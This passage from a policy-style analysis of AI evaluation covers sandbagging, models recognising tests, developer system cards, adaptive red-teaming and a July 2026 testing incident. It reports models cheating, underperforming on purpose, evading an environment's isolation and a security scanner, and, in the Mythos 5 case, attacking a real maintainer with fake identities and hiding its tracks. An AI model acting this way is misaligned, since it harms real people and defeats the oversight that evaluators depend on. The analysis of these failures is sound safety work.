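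People would still need to read transcripts, since new models may find new ways to cheat. Suppose the authority's 200 exercises, with five tries each, produce 1,000 transcripts per model, and a specialist needs half an hour to read each one. That is 500 hours of reading, which would take three people about a month, the longest period of early access that the American framework lets developers give the government. Reading a sample is faster but unreliable. If ten of the 1,000 transcripts contain successful cheating, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about one time in three.

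According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, AI reviewers can do much of this work, and CAISI has contributed to a joint paper with UK AISI and others on how to build them. CAISI's reviewers worked better when it gave them the intended solutions and examples of what to flag, and it combines verdicts from several reviewers. People still have to check the flagged cases and revise the reviewers' instructions. If a licence depends on the result, the developer may also dispute individual verdicts, which would take more time. UK AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may leave outside evaluators without enough time to verify their results.

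### Sandbagging by the model

Cheating leaves an action in the transcript that a reviewer can find, but sandbagging can look like an ordinary mistake, such as a plausible wrong answer about a laboratory procedure.

People can instruct a model to underperform, but *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites research in which some models did so spontaneously as part of wider scheming. Developers can also cause underperformance by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives the example of an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge that may only hide it. Training a model to stop refusing openly could also teach it to underperform instead.

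Psychologists can catch people who fake memory loss by looking for multiple-choice scores that are worse than guessing. On 200 questions with four options each, somebody who knows nothing will get about 50 right. A score of 30 would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the person probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested this method on small language models told to underperform. It did not expose them, because they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A more capable model could defeat the method by aiming for 50.

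Other methods try to recover the hidden ability, for instance by adding random noise to the model or, as described earlier, by retraining a copy. These methods need more access to the model than a question-and-answer test does.

### How researchers measure recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions the test. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They chose up to five questions for each model, because wording that worked well for one model could fail with another.

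Li and colleagues, who include two UK AISI researchers, use as their main measure the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guessed would score 0.5. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed model families. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

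Researchers can also look for remarks about testing in a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within months.

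However, a model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found a signal in each that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty test did not mention being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did.

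Anthropic now looks inside its models for cases in which awareness of being tested shapes a choice. It found strong signs of this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. An official would need both estimates to decide whether to trust the audit.

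### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found that when models detect a test, they may try harder to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced its stated awareness of being tested and increased misbehaviour.

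In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the less expected result. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its performance in opposite directions.

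peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a large effect in one newer model. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also fit OpenAI's finding, since the added line hinted at what the test was measuring.

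If the result holds up, it makes a reported fall in cheating less reassuring. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. Better training could explain the decline, but so could better recognition of tests. METR similarly warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol's successors could mean that they had learned to evade detection.

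Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence for this effect as mixed. Stated awareness of being tested raised refusals in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 but had little effect on other open models. Removing these statements may not remove the effect. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a certain style more often when they appeared to be in a test. After every detectable mention of testing was suppressed in one model's reasoning, it still used the style 7 percentage points more often in apparent tests.

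A conformity test is especially vulnerable to a model that recognises it, because the test is supposed to predict how the model treats the public. In the earlier example, a model must refuse at least 990 of 1,000 fraud requests. Suppose it refuses 99.8 per cent of requests that it recognises as a test and 95 per cent of the rest. If it recognises 900 of the 1,000 requests, it will refuse about 993 and pass. It will still help with one in twenty real fraud requests, because it does not mistake those for a test.

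A regulator that suspects this may have no sound way to correct the score, since the OpenAI results suggest that it could be either too high or too low. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested, but a regulator with a legal deadline would still have to decide.

### Whether a fixed format makes a test easier to recognise

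Some carmakers' emissions software recognised the official test from its fixed conditions, and a language model could in principle recognise a test from a familiar layout or style of question. When Li and colleagues asked three leading models about transcripts from a selection of existing benchmarks, more than 83 per cent of the answers identified the transcript as a test.

Layout seems to be one of the main clues models use to recognise a test. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that the ability of 37 open models to spot tests largely followed the benchmark's format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, similarly found that internal measurements of awareness in a small Llama model may reflect layout more than any understanding of the situation. These findings are a reason to doubt some claims about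 awareness, but they shouldn't reassure regulators much. If a test's layout changes how a model behaves, the test is unrepresentative whether or not the model understands why.

There is some evidence that publication adds to the problem. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment in which Deckenbach and others trained models on documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without saying that they recognised the tests. Heidari and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking the public benchmark BrowseComp and obtained the answers on two of 1,266 problems. It made 16 further attempts.

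The evidence makes it plausible that a published, unchanging test is easier to recognise, but doesn't show by how much, because none of this work compares the same official test before and after publication, or a fixed format with a changing one. Secrecy alone may not help much. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was, so a model might recognise a secret test with contrived tasks the first time it sees it. Li and colleagues suggest measuring how recognisable each test is and reporting that figure beside the results. An authority could take this measurement before adopting a suite and again with each new generation of models, and replace the most recognisable items.

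## Do developers' own tests keep up better?

Developers can replace a test within weeks, and OpenAI did so in several fields in 2026. Their questions are therefore newer than those in an official suite, but this has not stopped saturation. One of OpenAI's new tests was almost fully solved in the first report that included it, and for several others nobody knows what score would indicate danger. For its most serious finding of the year, OpenAI also relied on experts who let the model attack real software. Outsiders can rarely compare such results with another company's or check the decisions based on them.

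### From safety framework to system card

A developer's testing starts from its safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the developer will look for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

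These levels work as triggers, because a model that reaches one can still go on sale if the company judges its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on this basis on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the testing behind the decision.

In biology, OpenAI ran four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared the results with thresholds based on experts' scores. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions of this kind, so it also calculated each score counting refusals as correct.

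| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changed the outcome of the tacit-knowledge test. Without it, an official would have recorded a reassuring score that came largely from Astra's refusals. With three of the four results above the threshold, OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

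OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability with both automated tests and expert trials. Its staff gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system and told it to break into both. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts later found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

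Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI staff had to decide whether all this evidence amounted to attacks on "many" hardened systems, and they concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation about the safeguards, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

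Google DeepMind also leaves room for judgement. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", and Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments combine early-warning tests with a broader analysis of the model and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic, which works under a Responsible Scaling Policy, sometimes reasons by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model showed no new worrying tendencies and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This saves work, but any mistake about Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

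The last step is the system card, a public report on the tests and safeguards. Some laws now require large developers to publish such a summary. OpenAI leaves details that could help attackers out of its card and puts them in an internal report.

### What access and speed make possible

Developers can examine a model while they are still training it. One of OpenAI's older biology tests gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, though this was not in the instructions. OpenAI analysed transcripts and found that some interim versions of Astra had worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". The finished model scored zero on the test, so testers who saw only that version could easily have missed the fault.

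Developers can also build a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the training to refuse. This makes it much easier to tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to. OpenAI has let outside specialists question such a version directly, to get expert judgement that fixed tests may miss. A public authority could test one too, but only if the developer agreed or was legally required to cooperate.

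Employees' everyday use of a model can also expose failures before its public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples from limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model had instructions to post some results only to the company's Slack channel, but a public benchmark's rules called for posting them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub. On another task, it split an access credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

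The company's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. Earlier models usually gave up when they met such a barrier, so OpenAI had little reason to test them for persistence. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and replayed some of the original situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It concluded that no fixed suite can cover every possible behaviour.

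OpenAI's hacking tests show how quickly a developer can replace a test that a model has solved. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. When Astra solved it completely, OpenAI turned to its own version, built from flaws made public between June and August, and published the results in the system card on 3 September. By the formula given earlier, each month cut from drafting adds a month to a test's useful life.

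### Replacements that age quickly

The Astra system card records how many tests OpenAI had to drop or reconsider.

| Field | Dropped or under review | Reason | What OpenAI uses now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | An internal hacking contest and CVE-Bench | Saturated | Four public benchmarks, two internal ones and expert trials |
| Biology, High level | Two of the four tests, under review | Possibly saturated | The same four tests for now |
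| Biology, Critical level | Two of three design tests | The leaked clue in one, and scoring by another model's predictions in the other | Three new tests based on unpublished experiments, and one older test |
| AI research | Monorepo-Bench and OPQA | One was becoming saturated, and some problems in the other were unsolvable | Five tests introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Hidden malicious instructions | Two older tests | Saturated | Attacks by an automated red-teaming model |

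Some replacement tests were soon nearly saturated too. The card was the first in which OpenAI used SRE-Bench, a set of 262 programs that a model must analyse without seeing their source code. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 68.7 per cent of them when allowed four attempts at each, while Astra solved 99.2 per cent. OpenAI also says its revised test of machine-learning skills is more informative than the original but closer to saturation.

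ExploitBench had a problem besides its perfect score. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws during training inflated the result. In one task, Astra received a description of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control. To avoid this, OpenAI's refreshed version uses only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, but later models' training data will extend past those disclosures.

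The new biology tests leave plenty of room for higher scores, but their thresholds are less certain. In one test, a model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set the Critical threshold at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra's best score was 0.45. On a test about the effects of changes to a human protein, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40. OpenAI calls both thresholds preliminary. If both had been set at 0.40, Astra would have reached them. An agency would face the same difficulty, because new questions have no record of which scores have accompanied real danger.

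In hacking, the tests stopped providing reassurance before Astra was released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on recent test results and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The trials against real software contributed to that conclusion. Because a browser maker keeps repairing its product, the target stays current without anyone writing new questions. However, the result depends on the experts, the target and the time available.

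Anthropic reported a different kind of doubt in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, where it described itself as less certain after reports of incidents involving models' behaviour in hacking evaluations. Harder questions would do little to resolve this, because the concern is how models behave during a test. For alignment, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and describes the limits of each.

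OpenAI coped with saturation by changing its fixed tests often and relying on expert trials. A government agency could do both if it had the staff and legal freedom.

### Conflicts of interest and missing comparisons

A developer whose own test delays a launch can lose customers to its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and says that pausing its most capable models hurt its competitive position. State officials have taken the problem seriously too. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment when OpenAI restructured that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions.

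This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that money has changed a test result. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a change, however, when the same company chooses the test, runs it and interprets the score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party assessment to address this problem, an option discussed in a later section.

Companies' results are also hard to compare because their frameworks cover different risks. OpenAI's three categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also has a category for harmful manipulation. Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU's AI Act, explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

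Shared benchmarks make developers' results only partly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely, which raised scores slightly, and ran an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline. On another benchmark, it found the public scoring program inadequate and added an AI reviewer. These changes may all be improvements, but each makes it harder to compare scores between companies. OpenAI also warns that scores from its own earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

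Independent testers can have trouble producing a common score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes evaluations in which the model refused some questions, or Anthropic's software passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the score could combine answers from two models. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

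Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek V4 Pro, as described earlier, looked stronger on the benchmarks its developer reported than on CAISI's own. In a milder case, OpenAI removed a plot from the Astra card six days after publication and replaced it with examples. The plot compared measures of how often the model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI disclosed the change and said it wanted to reduce confusion, which may be true, but it alone decided what readers could see.

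### Moving thresholds and launch dates

A company can change its framework without a legislature's approval. In August, as Astra approached the Critical level, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. The timing invites suspicion, because the company could relax a rule just before it applied.

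Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest revision added "Tracked Capability Levels", which prompt assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a Critical level, and raised the security standard for misuse risks. A regulator that took two years over each revision would have made at most one in that time. But a developer can loosen its rules just as quickly.

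Launch dates may limit the time for testing, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI released Astra to the public only 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. Six days after the launch, the company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. Readers need that information to judge whether the model had improved in general or only on behaviour its training had covered. Almost two weeks later, OpenAI corrected health-related scores because it had set up the tests wrongly.

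These dates are consistent with hurried work but do not prove it, since companies can make mistakes even with plenty of time. In August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of this kind to strengthen its safeguards, so it was not putting speed above everything else.

### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a launch came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The second fault resembles the GitHub episode, so tests based on that summer's failures may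 have helped catch it.

OpenAI discussed the decision again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Stricter evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Models and their safeguards must now pass one review before they move from research to employee use and another before public release.

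OpenAI held the model back although no law required it to, and gave up a planned launch in a competitive market. The case shows that self-testing can lead to a costly decision. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra supports the same conclusion, although a high rating can also advertise a model's power to security customers.

It is harder to tell how much the tests contributed, because OpenAI was under other pressures. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. The announcement also came during OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models, which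 lasted from 20 September to 1 October and began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

One shelved model also doesn't show how many unsafe models a company releases. To estimate that, someone would have to examine the models that passed, including those from companies that have never announced a failure. OpenAI also set the passing standard itself. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell whether the model had improved or the standard had changed.

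## Does adaptive red-teaming keep up better?

Adaptive red-teaming finds new failures better than a fixed test does, because the testers attack the model's current defences and change their approach when an attempt fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way. They got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had let almost nothing through in their original tests. But officials cannot easily turn a red team's result into a pass mark, because a more skilled team might succeed where this one failed. Realistic exercises are also risky. In July 2026, models that UK AISI was testing took action against real people on the live internet.

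| | Fixed test | Adaptive red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | Covers only the failures its writers thought of | Can turn up failures nobody expected |
| **Repeatability** | Anyone with the items can run it again | A second team may get a different result |
| **Fairness** | Every developer faces the same items | Developers may face teams of unequal skill |
| **Cost** | Mostly in the writing, and cheap to rerun | Skilled people for every new model |
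| **Speed** | Quick to run but slow to replace | Slower to run, with no items to replace |

### How an exercise runs

An authority that wants to know whether an outsider could get a new model to give advice on biological weapons first decides how much access its testers will have. With full access, they can inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, while with less they see its answers and the probabilities behind them, or only the finished text. An ordinary customer sees only the text, but anyone who downloads an open model has full access. Government testers can get more access than customers do. In 2025, for example, developers voluntarily gave UK AISI and CAISI deep access to their systems, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

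The authority then writes a threat scenario, which describes the attacker and defines success. UK AISI looks for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a strong universal jailbreak must also produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The authority also sets a time budget, perhaps six testers for two weeks. OpenAI (2026) lists other matters to settle with outside testers, such as internet access, password handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping.

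In adaptive red-teaming, testers try an attack, see how close it came to working, revise the most promising attempt and repeat. A program can do the same, with one model proposing attacks and a score used to choose which to develop. In a fixed test, the prompts stay the same regardless of earlier results.

At the end, the team gives the developer enough detail to reproduce each failure. After the developer makes repairs, the team retries the original attack along with new variations, because a repair may block only the wording in the report. This last stage does not work for copies of a model that people have already downloaded, since the developer cannot repair them.

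### Abilities and safeguards need separate exercises

Testers should switch off a model's safeguards when measuring what it can do, so that refusals do not hide an ability. To find out whether the safeguards hold, they need to test the model with them on, in the form customers will use. An authority that measured only capabilities might ban a dangerous but well-guarded model. If it tested only the safeguards, it would not know how much harm a successful attack could do. UK AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

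UK AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The effort a developer puts into its safeguards seems to matter much more.

Adaptation does less to keep a test of ability current if the target stays the same. In UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, a model can choose its own route, but the machines and final goal are fixed. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two of OpenAI's Astra models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, beat the most difficult range the institute had built. A range that the best models can complete is saturated, just as a set of questions would be. Adaptation helps more with safeguards because developers keep changing them, so testers always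 have a new target.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested defences against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce harmful content. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The team followed each defence's original evaluation as far as possible and checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited a flaw in the scoring program.

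Against two of the prompt injection defences, fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an automated attacker that revised its attempts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The team also held an online competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. Participants succeeded in every competition scenario, while the fixed attack did not succeed in any.

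Not all of this gap comes from adaptation. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, so their attackers also worked harder than the original testers. They tested each defence alone, but a company may combine several. They tested whether a defence could be beaten and did not try to measure how much that would cost a criminal.

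Later experiments found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), one adaptive attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time against an AI agent with no defence. Two existing defences, tested separately, lowered the rate only to 39.9 and 35.2 per cent, although such defences can stop a fixed attack almost completely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50 per cent of the time against adaptive ones. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it would probably be lower across the whole benchmark. The researchers used so few because running every adaptive attack on every case was "prohibitively expensive".

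Fixed tests can also miss failures that develop over the course of a conversation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites work in which automated attackers did much better over a long conversation than with a single message. An official suite could include long conversations, but regulators would have to write the attacker's messages in advance, so the messages could not adapt to the model's replies.

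The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke stopped familiar attacks but not new ones. A model trained on a published test has much the same weakness, which can arise without anyone cheating.

### Hours of expert effort

UK AISI can report how long its experts took to defeat a model's safeguards, which is more informative than reporting only whether they succeeded. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness. For the second, they needed more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack.

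The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the rise as an improvement between model generations, but it compares only one pair of systems, in one of the most heavily defended fields. UK AISI says progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one compares. Simple attacks that anyone could find still worked on some recent models, and a model's safeguards were often much easier to bypass on subjects other than biology. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

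Expert time has one clear advantage over a percentage score: it has no maximum. If safeguards improve another 40-fold, the figure rises from 7 hours to 280, and testers can still tell the two models apart if they have enough expert time. But the figure can fall without any change in the model. Once somebody publishes a working attack, the next person may need only minutes. Software can also take over the work. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that it had an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A legal minimum of seven expert hours would therefore need regular revision, as would a fixed token budget.

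### Why a failed attack makes a poor pass mark

An obvious rule would be that a model passes if the red team cannot break it. The simplest version has a precise statistical meaning. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no success, set that chance to 5 per cent:

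(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the authority can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. That may not be low enough, because a million such attempts a day at that rate would produce 3,000 successes. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

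The attempts also have to be independent, and they seldom are. If the 1,000 prompts are 20 rewordings of each of 50 ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea work or fail together, the authority has made only 50 independent attempts, and the upper limit is about 6 per cent.

The bigger problem is that the limit applies only to attacks drawn the same way as the sample. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 always gets past the safeguards. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts at random has a 61 per cent chance of finding none of these. An attacker who tries 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it with a 100 per cent success rate. The average success rate over all prompts is still only 0.05 per cent, well within the authority's limit.

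The formula does not apply to a red team's attempts either, because each one depends on what the team learned from the last. An authority could treat each team as a single trial instead. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a similar team would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time, it would have to hire 59 teams and see all of them fail. Even then, the claim would hold only for teams with the same skill, time and access.

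A time limit has a related weakness, which is that the result depends on how fast the testers work. Suppose an average team has an even chance of breaking a model within 30 hours, and its chance of success is the same in every hour. If the law requires a model to survive for 40 hours, this one will pass about 40 per cent of the time. Against a team that works twice as fast, it will pass about 16 per cent of the time. A developer whose model failed could reasonably complain that a competitor had faced a weaker team, and a court would have trouble deciding whether that was true. A developer allowed to choose its own testers would have a reason to pick slow ones.

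A successful attack is much easier for an authority to use than a clean report. If a red team gets past the safeguards, others can repeat the attack, and the developer cannot dispute that it works. An authority could therefore require developers to fix any weaknesses a red team finds, without treating a clean report as proof of safety. It could also require red-teaming, as the law already does for some banks.

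### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's accident happened during a test of models' hacking ability. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the models open internet access because a real attacker would have it, and had disabled the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left public messages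 offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and shut down the runs within about an hour. They relied on general network monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

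Errors in the test contributed to the model going out of bounds. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope, but in other runs it did so even with the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but according to OpenAI, it did not explain how they could use the internet. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its red-teamers were therefore working under outdated test rules, even though they could adapt to new models.

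Other testers had similar accidents that summer. The security firm Irregular had told models that they were offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. The fictional target of one exercise had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that website. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic missed the fourth when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, so it widened the search to roughly 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

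### The delay and the follow-up

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. About nine weeks after the alert, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened its control of internet access, added monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and reviewed the design of its tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Open internet access, once standard in its hacking tests, now needs a specific justification. Anthropic also stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", WDEZ reports. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for the field to discuss common standards for internet access.

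OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during UK AISI's nine-week pause. A regulator whose licensing decisions depended on tests like these would have had to delay the launch or decide without the results. Testing with a fixed set of questions is much less likely to be interrupted this way, because a model that only answers questions has no way to reach the internet.

The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from a summary of the original run, with simulated replies in place of the internet. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, the model usually agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run. When the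 summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A question-and-answer test would have been misleading, because Mythos 5 knew the right answer and acted against it. Five of the six other models in the replays showed a similar gap between knowledge and action. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the findings.

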